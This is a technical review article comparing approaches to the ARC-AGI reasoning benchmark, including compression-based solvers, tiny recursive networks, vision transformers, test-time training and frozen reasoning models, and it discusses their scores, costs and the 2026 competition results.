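Seed 2 has to reproduce every known grid exactly, but the missing output can be anything. If the network gives the known grids a combined probability of P, it takes about 1/P random draws to produce them, and writing down the number of the successful draw takes about log₂(1/P) bits. For the mirror puzzle, this is the full 209 bits if the network gives every colour the same probability, but less than one bit if it gives the right colour a probability of 0.99 in each of the 63 known cells.

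To predict that well, the network needs some information about the particular puzzle, which it gets from z. Training therefore shifts z from pure noise, with distribution p = N(0, I), to a more informative distribution q = N(μ, Σ). This also has a price in bits. To imitate a draw from q, a program could draw from p again and again and accept each draw with probability min(1, c × q(z)/p(z)), where c is a small constant. Liao and Gu prove that the chance of accepting a draw is at least

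c/(1 + c) × exp(−KL(q‖p))

The expected number of draws is then at most (1 + c)/c × exp(KL(q‖p)). Its logarithm gives the length of seed 1, which is at most about KL(q‖p) plus a constant. Adding the lengths of the two seeds gives the loss that CompressARC minimises:

L = KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) − log P_θ(known grids | z)

Finding the actual seeds would take exponential time, so CompressARC uses their expected lengths instead. The first term penalises the network for every bit of information about the puzzle in z, and the second rewards it for reproducing the known grids. Copying the whole puzzle into z would therefore bring a larger penalty than computing whatever follows a rule and taking only the remaining details from z. The network's prediction for the missing grid varies during training, and the system submits two grids, roughly the ones predicted most often.

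In one puzzle, the solver must colour a set of boxes according to their direction from the centre. After 50 steps, CompressARC's answer had the dividing lines between the boxes in the right places and little else. By step 350, the outer boxes had the right colours. At the end of training, z held mainly the positions of the dividing lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is close to how a person would describe the puzzle. Liao and Gu call this a lucky run. In some repeats, z lost a necessary piece of information during training, and the system then typically failed to find the answer.

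CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and, according to ARC Prize, scored about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Liao and Gu also trained a standard image network, a U-Net, on each puzzle's demonstration pairs alone, and it solved only 0.75% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks. This baseline skipped puzzles in which the grid changes size, but the gap is still large. Gradient descent on a few solved examples achieves very little by itself, so CompressARC's success must come from its objective, its network design or both.

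The design contains a lot of knowledge about ARC. The network treats all colours, orientations and orders of the pairs alike, and z needs bits to make it favour one over another. The network also has special operations, such as shifting a grid by one cell or carrying a value across the grid in one direction. Liao and Gu believe that particular operations give the system particular abilities, such as cropping, filling gaps and joining dots with lines. The system can't count, rotate or reflect shapes, or extend a pattern over a long distance, so it would probably fail even the small mirror puzzle.

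The theory also has a gap. The template program would have to store the weights θ, but the loss doesn't include the bits needed to store them. A puzzle with eight full-size grids holds only about 24,000 bits, and 76,000 weights would take more than three times that even at one bit each. Liao and Gu admit that leaving them out is "somewhat reckless". They also give the reconstruction term a larger coefficient than the derivation calls for. These problems don't change the 20% score, but they mean the system doesn't minimise the length of a complete description, so the counting argument can't fully explain why it works.

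A later system supports the compression idea without a neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, which uses evolutionary search and hand-written pattern detectors to find programs that compress a puzzle. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2 at $0.000035 per task. An ensemble of AlexNot and NVARC scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

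### HRM and TRM: a small network that revises its answer

Most of the other small networks learn from many puzzles at once. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced HRM, a brain-inspired system with 27 million weights in which one network updates often and another rarely. It learned to solve difficult Sudokus and mazes from about 1,000 examples of each. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced the two networks with a single two-layer network with 7 million weights, called TRM.

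TRM keeps three sets of numbers: the puzzle input x, the current answer y, and a scratchpad z for intermediate results. It improves the answer in a loop:

```
repeat 16 times:
    repeat 3 times:
        repeat 6 times:
            z = network(x, y, z)      revise the scratchpad
        y = network(y, z)             revise the answer
    in training only: compare y with the correct output
                      and update the weights
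```

The weight update uses only the last of the three inner rounds, which saves memory. The next of the 16 steps then starts from the new y and z, so the network learns to improve a partly wrong answer. Jolicoeur-Martineau calls this deep supervision. The network also learns to predict whether its answer is already correct, so that training can move on to another puzzle early. In use, the model always runs all 16 steps with its weights fixed. That makes 336 passes through the same two layers, an effective depth of 672 layers with very few weights.

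After training on 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles, TRM solved 87.4% of 423,000 new ones, while HRM solved 55.0%. On 30 by 30 mazes with a shortest path of more than 110 steps, TRM solved 85.3% after 1,000 training examples and HRM 74.5%. An ordinary network of 27 million weights that predicted answers directly scored zero on both tasks, as did the language models in the comparison, which included DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini. Those language models date from early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) later raised HRM's Sudoku score to 96.9% with an improved version.

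TRM's Sudoku result is the clearest evidence that a scoped task may not need broad pretraining. But it isn't evidence for test-time training, because TRM learned the rules of Sudoku in advance and then stayed frozen, as the ARChitects' Sudoku model did. TRM also trained on more than the 1,000 examples reported, because Jolicoeur-Martineau made 1,000 valid shuffled copies of each puzzle, for a total of up to a million. Someone with 1,000 examples of a less regular task might have no way to multiply them.

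The design also has to suit the task. The best Sudoku version of TRM replaced attention with a simpler way of mixing information between cells, but that version solved none of the mazes. With attention, the Sudoku score fell to 74.7%. Adding layers also lowered the score, to 79.5% for a four-layer version with about the same total depth. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks overfit when data are scarce. A developer who trains a small network from scratch therefore has to find a suitable design for each task, which takes time and requires examples to test on.

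TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40.3% and 5.0% for HRM. It beat several commercial reasoning models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 37.0% and 4.9%, but Grok 4 scored higher, at 66.7% and 16.0%.

The ARC version works differently from the Sudoku version because every puzzle has its own rule. When TRM answers, it receives one input grid and the puzzle's embedding, a learned list of numbers that identifies the puzzle. It doesn't receive the demonstration pairs as input. The only way to learn the embedding for a test puzzle is to train on that puzzle's demonstration pairs. Jolicoeur-Martineau therefore put the evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs into the same training run as the public training tasks, along with 160 tasks from ConceptARC, a related collection. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that the model solved nothing with a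 blank or random embedding.

The figure of 7 million weights for TRM leaves out the embeddings. Each of the 1,000 altered copies of a puzzle gets its own embedding of 512 numbers. With 960 puzzles, the embeddings add as many as 490 million weights, though the network uses only one embedding at a time. Vakde argues that this makes the model more like a lookup table and that 7 million is the number of active weights.

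### What accounts for HRM's score

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested HRM's parts separately in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. On the semi-private tasks, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, 8 points below its public score, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize did not consider the ARC-AGI-2 score meaningful progress.

The two-network hierarchy in HRM mattered little. HRM scored 39.0% on ARC, and an ordinary network of similar size scored 35.7%. Poggio Lab describes a similar result on Sudoku, where eight identical layers run in a loop did about as well as the two-part design. Training the model to improve its answer over several steps mattered far more, raising its ARC score from 19% to 39%.

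*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* reports that TRM reaches most of its accuracy at the first step of its loop. The loop may therefore help mostly by making training more effective, and much less by giving the model extra steps when it answers. Voting over 1,000 altered copies of the puzzle adds about 11 points.

ARC Prize also found that HRM gained little from learning other puzzles. When the team trained it only on the evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs, without the public training tasks, it still scored 31%. Most of its ability on a test puzzle came from training on that puzzle and its altered copies. About 300 copies of each puzzle were enough, though the original paper used 1,000. In this respect HRM is close to CompressARC, even though HRM's makers presented it as a new architecture for reasoning.

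Later models have improved on TRM's scores, mostly with more training or larger networks. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2 with the same data as TRM and the same number of passes over it. It also cites URM, a related model with twice as many layers and twice as many passes, which scored 53.8% and 16.0% on the two benchmarks with a single attempt per task. In *Tiny Recursive Model Trained on Concept ARC ARC AGI II Training*, Trelis reached about 15% on ARC-AGI-2 by training TRM for twice as long and adding RE-ARC puzzles. Extra training and data seem to raise the ARC-AGI-2 score more than a better loop does.

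Long training also made the original TRM impractical for the ARC competition. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* reports that the full run takes about 750,000 steps, while the contest's time limit allowed about 15,000, each with half as many examples. That left time to process only about 1% as many examples as the full run, so the practical option was to train the network on public puzzles beforehand and adapt it during the contest.

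### VARC: puzzles as pictures

*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) observes that ideas such as reflection, symmetry and gravity are visual. Language models receive a grid as a string of tokens, so cells that touch vertically can be far apart in that string. VARC, the paper's method, instead treats each puzzle as turning one image into another.

A program enlarges the input grid by a random whole-number factor and places it somewhere on a 64 by 64 canvas. A vision transformer, a standard image network, then divides the canvas into 2 by 2 patches and predicts a colour for every position. The main version has 18 million weights. The network receives one input grid and a task token, a learned list of numbers that works like TRM's embedding. Training minimises the ordinary cross-entropy loss on each output cell.

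VARC trains in two stages. Before any test task arrives, the network trains on the 400 public training tasks, with 1,000 extra pairs for each from RE-ARC, or about 400,000 pairs. For each test task, the program creates a new random task token and trains the network for about 70 seconds on one graphics processor. This training uses the task's demonstration pairs and flipped, rotated and recoloured copies of them, each with its own token. The network then predicts the output from 510 placements and sizes of the test grid, and the two most common predictions become its attempts.

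This solved 54.5% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% of those in ARC-AGI-2. A combination of two networks, each adapted four times, solved 60.4% and 11.1%. The 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1 roughly matches the average person's 60.2%.

Much of the score depends on assumptions about images that are built into the system. Without two-dimensional positions, patches, and random shifting and resizing of the grids, the same network scored 27.7 points lower. Resizing accounted for 6.2 of those points. As with TRM, adding weights stopped helping beyond a certain size. A version with 66 million weights fitted its training data better but did no better on the test, scoring 53.0%.

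VARC also helps explain why Akyürek and colleagues' model did worse without solved pairs in its input. VARC's input has no solved pairs either, but the separate token for each altered copy identifies the rule. A small network can store the rule in its weights and a task token, provided that something identifies which version of the rule applies, so TTT doesn't have to work by making a model better at using the examples in its input.

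Hu and colleagues also compared training on each test task separately with training on all of them together. Separate training scored about 10 points higher, even though joint training gives the network more data. They suggest that too much training on the test tasks makes the network forget what it learned earlier. This fits the lower score that Akyürek and colleagues got with one shared adapter.

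### A transformer for 67 cents

HRM, TRM and VARC each have a distinctive design. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* tests whether an ordinary transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can do as well with so little data. Its eight-layer model starts from random weights and trains for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The model scored 44% on the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation tasks, about the same as TRM, and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Renting the card for all the training and all the answers cost 67 cents.

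The model trains on tasks from ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and ConceptARC in a single run. Like TRM, it also trains on the evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs, with the test outputs hidden. An earlier version, described in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, learned to predict the input grids as well as the outputs, on the theory that compressing the whole puzzle would teach it more. It scored 27.5% for about $2. The newer model predicts only the outputs and scores higher, but Vakde also doubled the number of layers, modernised the network and varied the data more. With input prediction restored, the newer model still scored around 40%, so the larger gains must have come from the other changes.

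Two changes to the data format each cut the score to 24%: replacing the three-dimensional position code with a one-dimensional one, and removing the embedding that identifies each task. The model doesn't use TRM's loop, so Vakde concluded that others had given recursion too much credit. That seems fair for ARC, where a plain transformer matched TRM with far less computation, but it doesn't explain the Sudoku results, where direct prediction failed completely.

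A small transformer may be able to do little before it adapts. N8Programs reports in *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints* that another such model, with 50 million weights, solved 9% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation tasks when frozen. After TTT it solved 47.75%, and combining three separately adapted copies raised this to 51.5%. TTT doesn't account for the whole difference, because the frozen score comes from a single direct prediction, whereas the adapted model could vote over 128 altered versions and make two attempts.

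### What "no pretraining" means in each case

One objection is that most of these systems train on much more than the puzzle they are solving. They use no internet text, but they train on hundreds of other ARC tasks, and some also use thousands of generated examples. Several train on all the test tasks at once.

| System | Training before the test tasks arrive | Training that uses the test tasks | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
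| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CompressARC | None | One task at a time | 20% | About 4% |
| HRM | None | All tasks together, with the public training tasks | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | None | All tasks together, with the public training tasks and ConceptARC | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| VARC | 400 public training tasks and about 400,000 generated pairs | One task at a time | 54.5% | 8.3% |
| Vakde's transformer | None | All tasks together, with other ARC tasks and ConceptARC | 44% | 7% |

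Vakde responds to the complaint that this amounts to training on the test by saying that the phrase refers to training on the test answers, which the model never received. This defence is sound. ARC gives every solver the demonstration pairs, and a solver can't work out the rule without them. TTT for language models uses the same pairs, and the contest delivers its tasks in a batch.

The objection to joint training is stronger, and Vakde accepts that it has some merit, since a user with a single new task has no other test tasks to pool it with. Scores also fall sharply without the extra puzzles. When Vakde trained the same transformer on each task separately, as CompressARC does, it scored 20%. This removed both the public training tasks and the other test tasks, so the result doesn't show which removal lowered the score more. VARC scored 26.4% without its first stage of training, less than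 half its full score.

These results agree fairly well. Three very different networks solved between 20% and 26.4% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation tasks with little or nothing to learn from except the task itself. With a few hundred related tasks, the same kinds of networks solved 44% to 54.5%. So a task's own examples are sometimes enough, but not for most ARC tasks. It is safer to claim that a network can learn a narrow task from a modest collection of related tasks, with no internet text. VARC shows that training on the other test tasks is unnecessary, because the network can learn from the related tasks in advance and then adapt to each test task separately. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) varies the amount of each kind of training under controlled conditions, although its versions of VARC and TRM differ from the originals.

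In many jobs, even a few hundred training tasks would be hard to get. People designed ARC's training tasks to cover the concepts that the test tasks use, and RE-ARC also required a hand-written generator for each one. The developers of small models also add knowledge when they design the network and choose how to alter the puzzles. Vakde dislikes both synthetic data and hand-built assumptions because they hide how efficiently a model learns, but still had to use altered copies of the puzzles. In these systems, human knowledge about one type of puzzle replaces much of the background knowledge that broad pretraining would supply. Adding that knowledge by hand may be worthwhile for a company that will run the same task millions of times, but not for a task that comes up once.

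The highest known score for a small model on ARC-AGI-2 is 35.69% on the public leaderboard, which *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports for a model with 76 million weights trained from scratch. NVARC won the 2025 contest with 24.03% on the private set, using a pretrained language model about fifty times larger. Faisal's article doesn't identify the small model's developer, its training data or whether it trained at test time. "From scratch" rules out starting from a pretrained language model, but not training on millions of synthetic puzzles. If the model learned only from ARC's public tasks, its score would be the best evidence so far that small datasets are enough. If it used something like NVARC's 3.26 million samples, the score would instead show that a small network can make good use of a lot of in-domain data.

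## The case for a broadly pretrained model with frozen weights

A network that starts from random weights has to learn what a line or a mirror image is before it can learn that a puzzle uses one. A large language model has already been trained on many examples of both in text and code. People who prefer frozen models think this leaves much less to learn from a new puzzle, because the model only has to work out which familiar concepts the puzzle combines. It can do so by reasoning in its context. The resulting rule may be short enough to write in a sentence or a line of code, in which case, on this view, it doesn't need to be stored in the weights.

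The compression argument from the previous section gives this some support, because a rule is short only in a language that suits it. Liao and Gu had to build suitable operations into CompressARC by hand. In Python, reversing a row takes six characters, and any model trained on code has seen them many times. Hand-written knowledge can replace some of what a model learns in pretraining, but it doesn't go as far. AlexNot, Case and Danger's program search, uses no neural network. Frozen language models that write programs now score several times as much on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks as AlexNot did on the public ones.

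### Writing a rule and checking it

The method is easiest to follow on the small mirror puzzle from the first section. Suppose the model's first guess is that every coloured cell slides to the right edge. It writes the guess as a program:

```python
def transform(grid):
    return [[0] * row.count(0) + [c for c in row if c != 0]
            for row in grid]
```

A checker runs the program on the three demonstration inputs. Pairs 1 and 2 come out right. In pair 3 the bottom row is right, but the program leaves the top row as 0 4 7, and the correct output has 7 4 0. The checker adds this mismatch to the model's input. The row has the right cells in the opposite order, which points to a reflection, so the model tries again:

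```python
def transform(grid):
    return [row[::-1] for row in grid]
```

This version reproduces all three outputs. On the test input it correctly gives 0 0 5, 0 6 5 and 8 0 0. A slide in *Do LLMs have fluid intelligence?* shows a language model following the same steps. Its first program fails on a demonstration pair, the model suggests that the rule involves gravity, and a later program passes.

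Test-time training would learn from the same row, through the high loss that the push rule gets in practice task C of the second section. Side by side, the two procedures are

p_(i+1) ~ LM( · | pairs, p_i, errors of p_i )

θ_(i+1) = θ_i − η∇L(θ_i; practice tasks built from the pairs)

where p_i is the program after i revisions and θ_i the weights after i updates. Chollet and colleagues, in their report on the 2025 contest, call both of them refinement loops, meaning procedures that repeatedly turn a program into a slightly better one with the help of feedback. In TTT, the program is the network's weights.

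Whether the rule ends up in a program or in a network's weights does matter in practice. A computer runs a correct program without the single-cell errors that make a network's whole grid wrong, and people can read the program. But TTT gets a signal from every cell, and the rule it learns doesn't have to be one that anyone could write down. That suits the loosely defined visual judgements on which Li and colleagues' direct predictor did better.

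Passing the check is also little evidence that the program will work on new grids. The model has usually read all the pairs before it writes the program, so the check only confirms that the program fits those examples. A leave-one-out task at least hides one output from the network while it predicts.

Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes a system that writes its rules in English rather than in code. The language model Grok 4 proposes 30 sets of instructions for a puzzle. If none of them fits every example pair, the system revises each of the best five. If that also fails, it shows the best five to the model together and asks for five new ones. English can express rules that would be awkward to program, but a language model then has to carry out the instructions, so a failed check may mean that the rule is wrong or that the model followed it incorrectly.

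### Revising one guess or making many

Practitioners disagree about whether revision is a good use of computing time. Poetiq built a refinement harness, a program that calls a commercial model repeatedly and feeds its errors back to it. Chollet and colleagues verified that the harness raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. The cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31, about 38 times as much.

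Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, reports that repeated refinement made results worse. Once a model has committed to a guess, its revisions tend to stay close to that guess, and on hard puzzles the common guess is often wrong. Land's system therefore generates up to 29 candidates independently, some from text, some from pictures of the grids and some from code. Three judge models each read all the reasoning behind the candidates and rank the two best answers. The system used hosted models with fixed weights and scored 72.9% on the semi-private tasks, at $38.99 per task.

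The judges solved seven more test cases than a simple majority vote would have, and accounted for 13% of the total cost. Land compares the result with 54.0% for Gemini 3 Pro on its own, but that figure matches the one for Gemini with Poetiq's harness, so the gap to the model alone was probably wider. For some puzzles, none of the 29 candidates was correct, so the judges had no right answer to pick. In one of these puzzles, coloured particles sit inside spaceship-like shapes, at the exhaust end, and the rule moves them out in front of the nose.

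Differences in feedback may explain the disagreement. But Poetiq's gain and Land's loss come from different models, prompts and budgets, and neither result isolates the effect of revision. Both systems still show that a frozen model's first answer can be much worse than what the same weights can produce.

### What longer reasoning does to the same weights

Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model with 27 billion weights, scored much higher on ARC-AGI-2 at higher reasoning settings, with no change to its weights. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* gives the scores from the ARC Prize Foundation's tests on the semi-private tasks: 1.5% with reasoning switched off, 22.8% at the low setting and 42.4% at the highest.

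That is hard to reconcile with the strong argument for test-time training, which holds that a model must store a new rule in its weights. It is compatible with the weaker claim that a solver must adapt to each task in some way, because a long chain of reasoning is also a form of adaptation. Chollet and colleagues describe the chain as a program in natural language, and they point to passages in which a model detects that a guess fails on one of the pairs and re-examines it.

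Fine-tuning did almost nothing for this model when it answered without reasoning. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh fine-tuned it on 37,201 examples to write the output grid immediately, and it then scored 2.08%. The fine-tuning took place before the test, so it wasn't TTT, and most of the examples were synthetic, but the result suggests that most of this model's ability on ARC-AGI-2 comes from its reasoning.

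Reasoning length alone is a poor measure of useful work. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Google's slower Deep Think version used 138,000 on the same puzzle.

### Three models on the same computer

Nguyen and Trinh also come closest to directly comparing a TTT system with frozen reasoning models. They ran three open models under the 2026 competition's conditions, with four 24 GB graphics cards, twelve hours and no internet connection. In that time, a system has to answer 240 hidden tasks with about 340 test inputs. They report scores on the 120 semi-private tasks, from 189 runs in total.

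The smallest model was NVARC's 4-billion-weight network, which trains an adapter on every puzzle. The middle one was Qwen3.8-27B. The largest, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many small parts, only a few of which process any given token. About 6 billion of its 125 billion weights are active at a time.

| System | Weights during the test | Score | Runs behind the score |
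| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVARC 4B, no TTT and no search | Frozen | 10.42% | One |
| NVARC 4B as released | Updated on each puzzle | 28.96% | Mean of four |
| NVARC 4B, further fine-tuned and rescheduled | Updated on each puzzle | 33.06% | Mean of five |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Frozen | 44.03% | Best single run |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Frozen | 56.67% | Best single run |

The figures for the frozen reasoning models come from their best runs, so they slightly overstate typical performance. When Nguyen and Trinh repeated identical NVARC configurations, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.94 points. If the other models vary as much, a difference of less than about 5.4 points between two single runs could easily be chance. The gaps between the three models are all larger than that.

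TTT mattered a great deal to NVARC's small model. Removing both TTT and the search over candidate grids lowered the score by more than 18 points, even though the 27-billion-weight model helped to choose among the candidates. But the small model has a vocabulary of only 16 tokens, mostly colours and markers, so it can't write a sentence or a program. The result is therefore weak evidence about the frozen models in this debate, which can reason in words.

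Size is the most obvious confound, but the larger Qwen model did better only when it had more tokens for reasoning. With two attempts of 64,000 reasoning tokens each on the public tasks, the two Qwen models tied at just under 50%. With a limit of 96,000 tokens on a selection of hard inputs, the larger model solved an average of 26 out of 82, compared with 13 for the smaller one. Reasoning at that length was hard to fit into the contest because the full network left so little memory for work in progress. In a simulation, it failed to answer 160 of about 343 inputs.

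Nguyen and Trinh freed memory by cutting the number of experts in each layer from 512 to 296. This let them raise the number of requests running at once from about 19 to 56. Together with better prompts and scheduling, the change raised the score from 25.00% to 56.67%. They did not fine-tune the model, although they used its behaviour on ARC training puzzles to decide which experts to keep.

The 27-billion-weight model was fine-tuned before the test on 1,036 of its own chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers. This makes the comparison less clean, but the fine-tuning seems to have contributed little. With one attempt and the same token limit, the fine-tuned version solved 63 of 172 public test inputs and the original solved 57, a difference within chance. Most of the improvement from 26.81% to 44.03% came from how the system used its twelve hours. When the model ran out of tokens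 and had to answer at once, it was right only 8% of the time, so a schedule that let more attempts finish helped more than extra training data. The original model scored 42.4% without a time limit, which also suggests that fine-tuning contributed little.

The NVARC model had much more in-domain training than either reasoning model, including 1,920 real ARC tasks that Nguyen and Trinh added, so ARC practice can't explain the reasoning models' lead. Under this budget, a general model that reasons beat a small specialist that trains on each puzzle. However, no run trained either reasoning model on the test puzzles, so it is unknown whether that would have improved their results. The large model barely fit in this hardware's memory even when frozen, and training needs additional memory.

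One run combined the two systems, giving NVARC's the first four and a half hours and the 27-billion-weight reasoning model the rest. It scored 40.28%, slightly below the reasoning model alone, though the difference is within the noise. Running TTT left the reasoning model less time to work on the tasks.

### What the program checks added

There is little evidence that running programs on the demonstration pairs accounts for much of the frozen models' success. None of the 27-billion-weight model's 344 attempts on the public tasks contained any Python. To get programs from it, Nguyen and Trinh had to add a prompt after each answer that opened a function for the model to complete.

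Of the 344 programs the model then wrote, 98 reproduced every demonstration pair, and 76 of those were right on the test input. So about 22% of the programs that fit the demonstration pairs were wrong, compared with about 9% in Li and colleagues' work on ARC-AGI-1. Harder puzzles probably allow more rules that fit the pairs by accident.

Another trial used the fine-tuned model and chose a passing program's output over the directly written grid. This corrected the answers for 9 of 172 inputs without losing any correct ones, and used under 5% of the tokens. On the hidden tasks, the score rose from 33.61% to 37.22%. The gain is plausible but too small to be sure of from one run each.

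Another version of the large model could submit a program partway through its reasoning, see which cells were wrong, and try once more. In a trial on the public tasks, 87 of 172 inputs had a passing program at the first check and another 25 at the second. The checker saved time, and halfway through the twelve hours this version led the one that answered directly by four percentage points. By the end, the direct version had nearly caught up, having solved 59.9% of the inputs compared with 60.5%.

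One likely reason is that a reasoning model already checks its guesses in text, so an external verifier adds little that the model couldn't find by rechecking the example pairs itself. ARC grids are small enough for the model to do this. A verifier might help much more on a task where the model can't easily see its own mistakes.

### More synthetic practice did not help

If frozen models do well because they already know so much, more puzzles of the right kind might let a small model catch up. To make such puzzles, Nguyen and Trinh built 12,000 rules as short programs, admitting a rule only if it behaved differently from all the others on a fixed collection of inputs. They generated puzzles for each rule and threw out any puzzle whose pairs also fitted a rule on a shortlist of similar ones, or that could be solved by one of 12 shortcuts, such as copying the input or swapping a colour. That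 left 95,993 puzzles.

None of the synthetic puzzles improved the NVARC model. Further training on the 1,920 real tasks alone raised its average to 31.72%, while a version trained on the real tasks and the whole synthetic collection scored 28.61%, about the same as the released model. Runs using a model trained with synthetic puzzles scored between 26.5% and 29.3% across several recipes and three generators.

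Training on generated puzzles can teach a model to solve that generator's puzzles without improving its performance on real ones. In one recipe, the model trained on 36,000 puzzles from a generator that covered every grid size. Its score on new puzzles from that generator rose from 14 to 148 out of 240, but its score on 47 real test inputs fell from 9 to 8.

The puzzles differed from ARC in ways that may explain this. In the main collection, only 10% of outputs had the same shape as the input, compared with 70% in the public evaluation tasks, and colours changed their roles from pair to pair. Nguyen and Trinh did not test this explanation. The result counts against the idea that having many valid, distinct and carefully checked puzzles is enough, but not against synthetic data in general, since about 90% of the puzzles behind the released NVARC model were also synthetic.

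One kind of synthetic data hurt the reasoning model even more. When its training data included 1,284 explanations of rules, written with the answer already known, it solved 9 of 172 inputs instead of 37. Most of its attempts now began with a summary of the solution, and none of those was correct. The explanations had apparently trained it to state a rule without searching for one. If so, a frozen reasoning model's value on a new puzzle comes from its habit of searching, and its stock of concepts is not enough alone.

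### The 2026 competition

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly after that. According to Faisal, four teams in the 2026 contest scored above 85% on the private tasks, the threshold for the Grand Prize. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and the research group Tufa Labs came second. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports Chen's score and the award of the contest's first Grand Prize.

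The published accounts don't justify counting this as a victory for frozen models. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, a term that can also cover search with fixed weights. Neither article states whether Chen, Tufa Labs or the other two teams trained on the test puzzles. All the winning solutions are open source, so anyone can find out by reading the code.

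*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a leading entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which ranks entries by their results on the semi-private tasks. In this entry, several coding agents work on a puzzle independently, each writing and testing programs in its own workspace. Another agent, the refiner, then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate outputs.

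The weights appear to have stayed fixed during the test. The system loads them when the run starts, and Frieder describes no training on the ARC-AGI-2 test puzzles. However, the only explicit statement that no weights change is about the ARC-AGI-3 games. Before the test, the team recorded its agents at work and used the records for distillation, in which the compressed model learns to imitate a better one, and for reinforcement learning, which makes successful behaviour more likely. One of the final submissions used weights from the reinforcement learning, though the 87.22% may have come from a different submission.

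This result is useful because it came from the same model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on the same four graphics cards and with the same twelve hours as in Nguyen and Trinh's work. (Frieder's count of 176 billion weights includes a large lookup table that the other count leaves out.) The score was 30 points higher. Frieder also removed experts from the network, stored the rest at three bits per weight, and sped up generation with a small helper model that drafts the next tokens. No single part explains the difference, as the paper's title suggests, and the two systems differ in too many ways to work out how much each part contributed.

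The weak frozen scores of 2024 came from models that wrote the grid directly. By late 2026, a compressed open model that fitted on the same kind of machine as everyone else's could solve most of ARC-AGI-2, apparently without changing a weight. This result matters more to the case for frozen weights than the 91.25%, because ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 no longer support the argument that learning a new rule from three examples requires gradient updates.

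### Does the model only succeed where it already knows the domain?

Chollet and colleagues accept much of this, but with limits. In January 2026 they wrote that reasoning models can reliably automate a domain as long as the pretraining data covers the knowledge the domain needs and the task provides feedback that a program can verify. Mathematics and competitive programming meet both conditions. They think that human reasoning doesn't depend on prior knowledge in the same way, and that building a machine that adapts as efficiently as people do would require new ideas.

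They argue that ARC had come to meet the first condition, by accident or on purpose. Their test program gives a model the grids as arrays of integers and mentions neither ARC nor colours. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. If the model could recognise the benchmark from the format alone, its training data must have included a lot of ARC material.

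Gemini could have learned the colour key from the public tasks and the discussion around them, without having seen the hidden ones. Still, if the hidden tasks resemble the public ones closely enough, a model with plenty of practice on the public ones can do well without being able to handle anything unfamiliar. Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much this helped.

Doing better on public tasks than on hidden ones would be another sign of contamination. The Decoder's *The ARC Benchmark's Fall Marks Another Casualty of Relentless AI Optimization* cites Poetiq's finding that many language models do much worse on the semi-private set than on the public one. Harder hidden tasks may explain this on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, where the sets are matched, the gap is small or absent in two well-documented cases. Land's system scored 76.1% on the public tasks and 72.9% on the semi-private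 ones. In the foundation's test, Qwen3.8-27B fully solved 40 of the 120 public tasks, or 33%, and scored 42.4% on the semi-private set, where it could also earn partial credit on tasks with several inputs. Memorised answers can't have contributed much to either result, but familiarity with the style of puzzle could have, since it would help equally on both sets.

The 2026 scores fit the argument but are a weak test of it. ARC-AGI-2 has exact answers and an enormous amount of public practice material, so success there is expected if the argument is right. Chollet and colleagues had also judged that the remaining accuracy gap was mainly an engineering problem. A 91.25% score within the year and Frieder's long list of engineering measures support that judgment.

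The problem is the word "coverage". A model can't have learned the hidden puzzles' rules in advance, so coverage has to mean that it knows the concepts from which people build such rules. That definition is very broad. Faisal says that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had no written proof before. Such a result would formally satisfy both conditions, because mathematics has good coverage and checkable answers, but a limit that allows it excludes very little. Without a way to say beforehand which domains are covered, we risk counting a domain as covered whenever models turn out to solve its problems.

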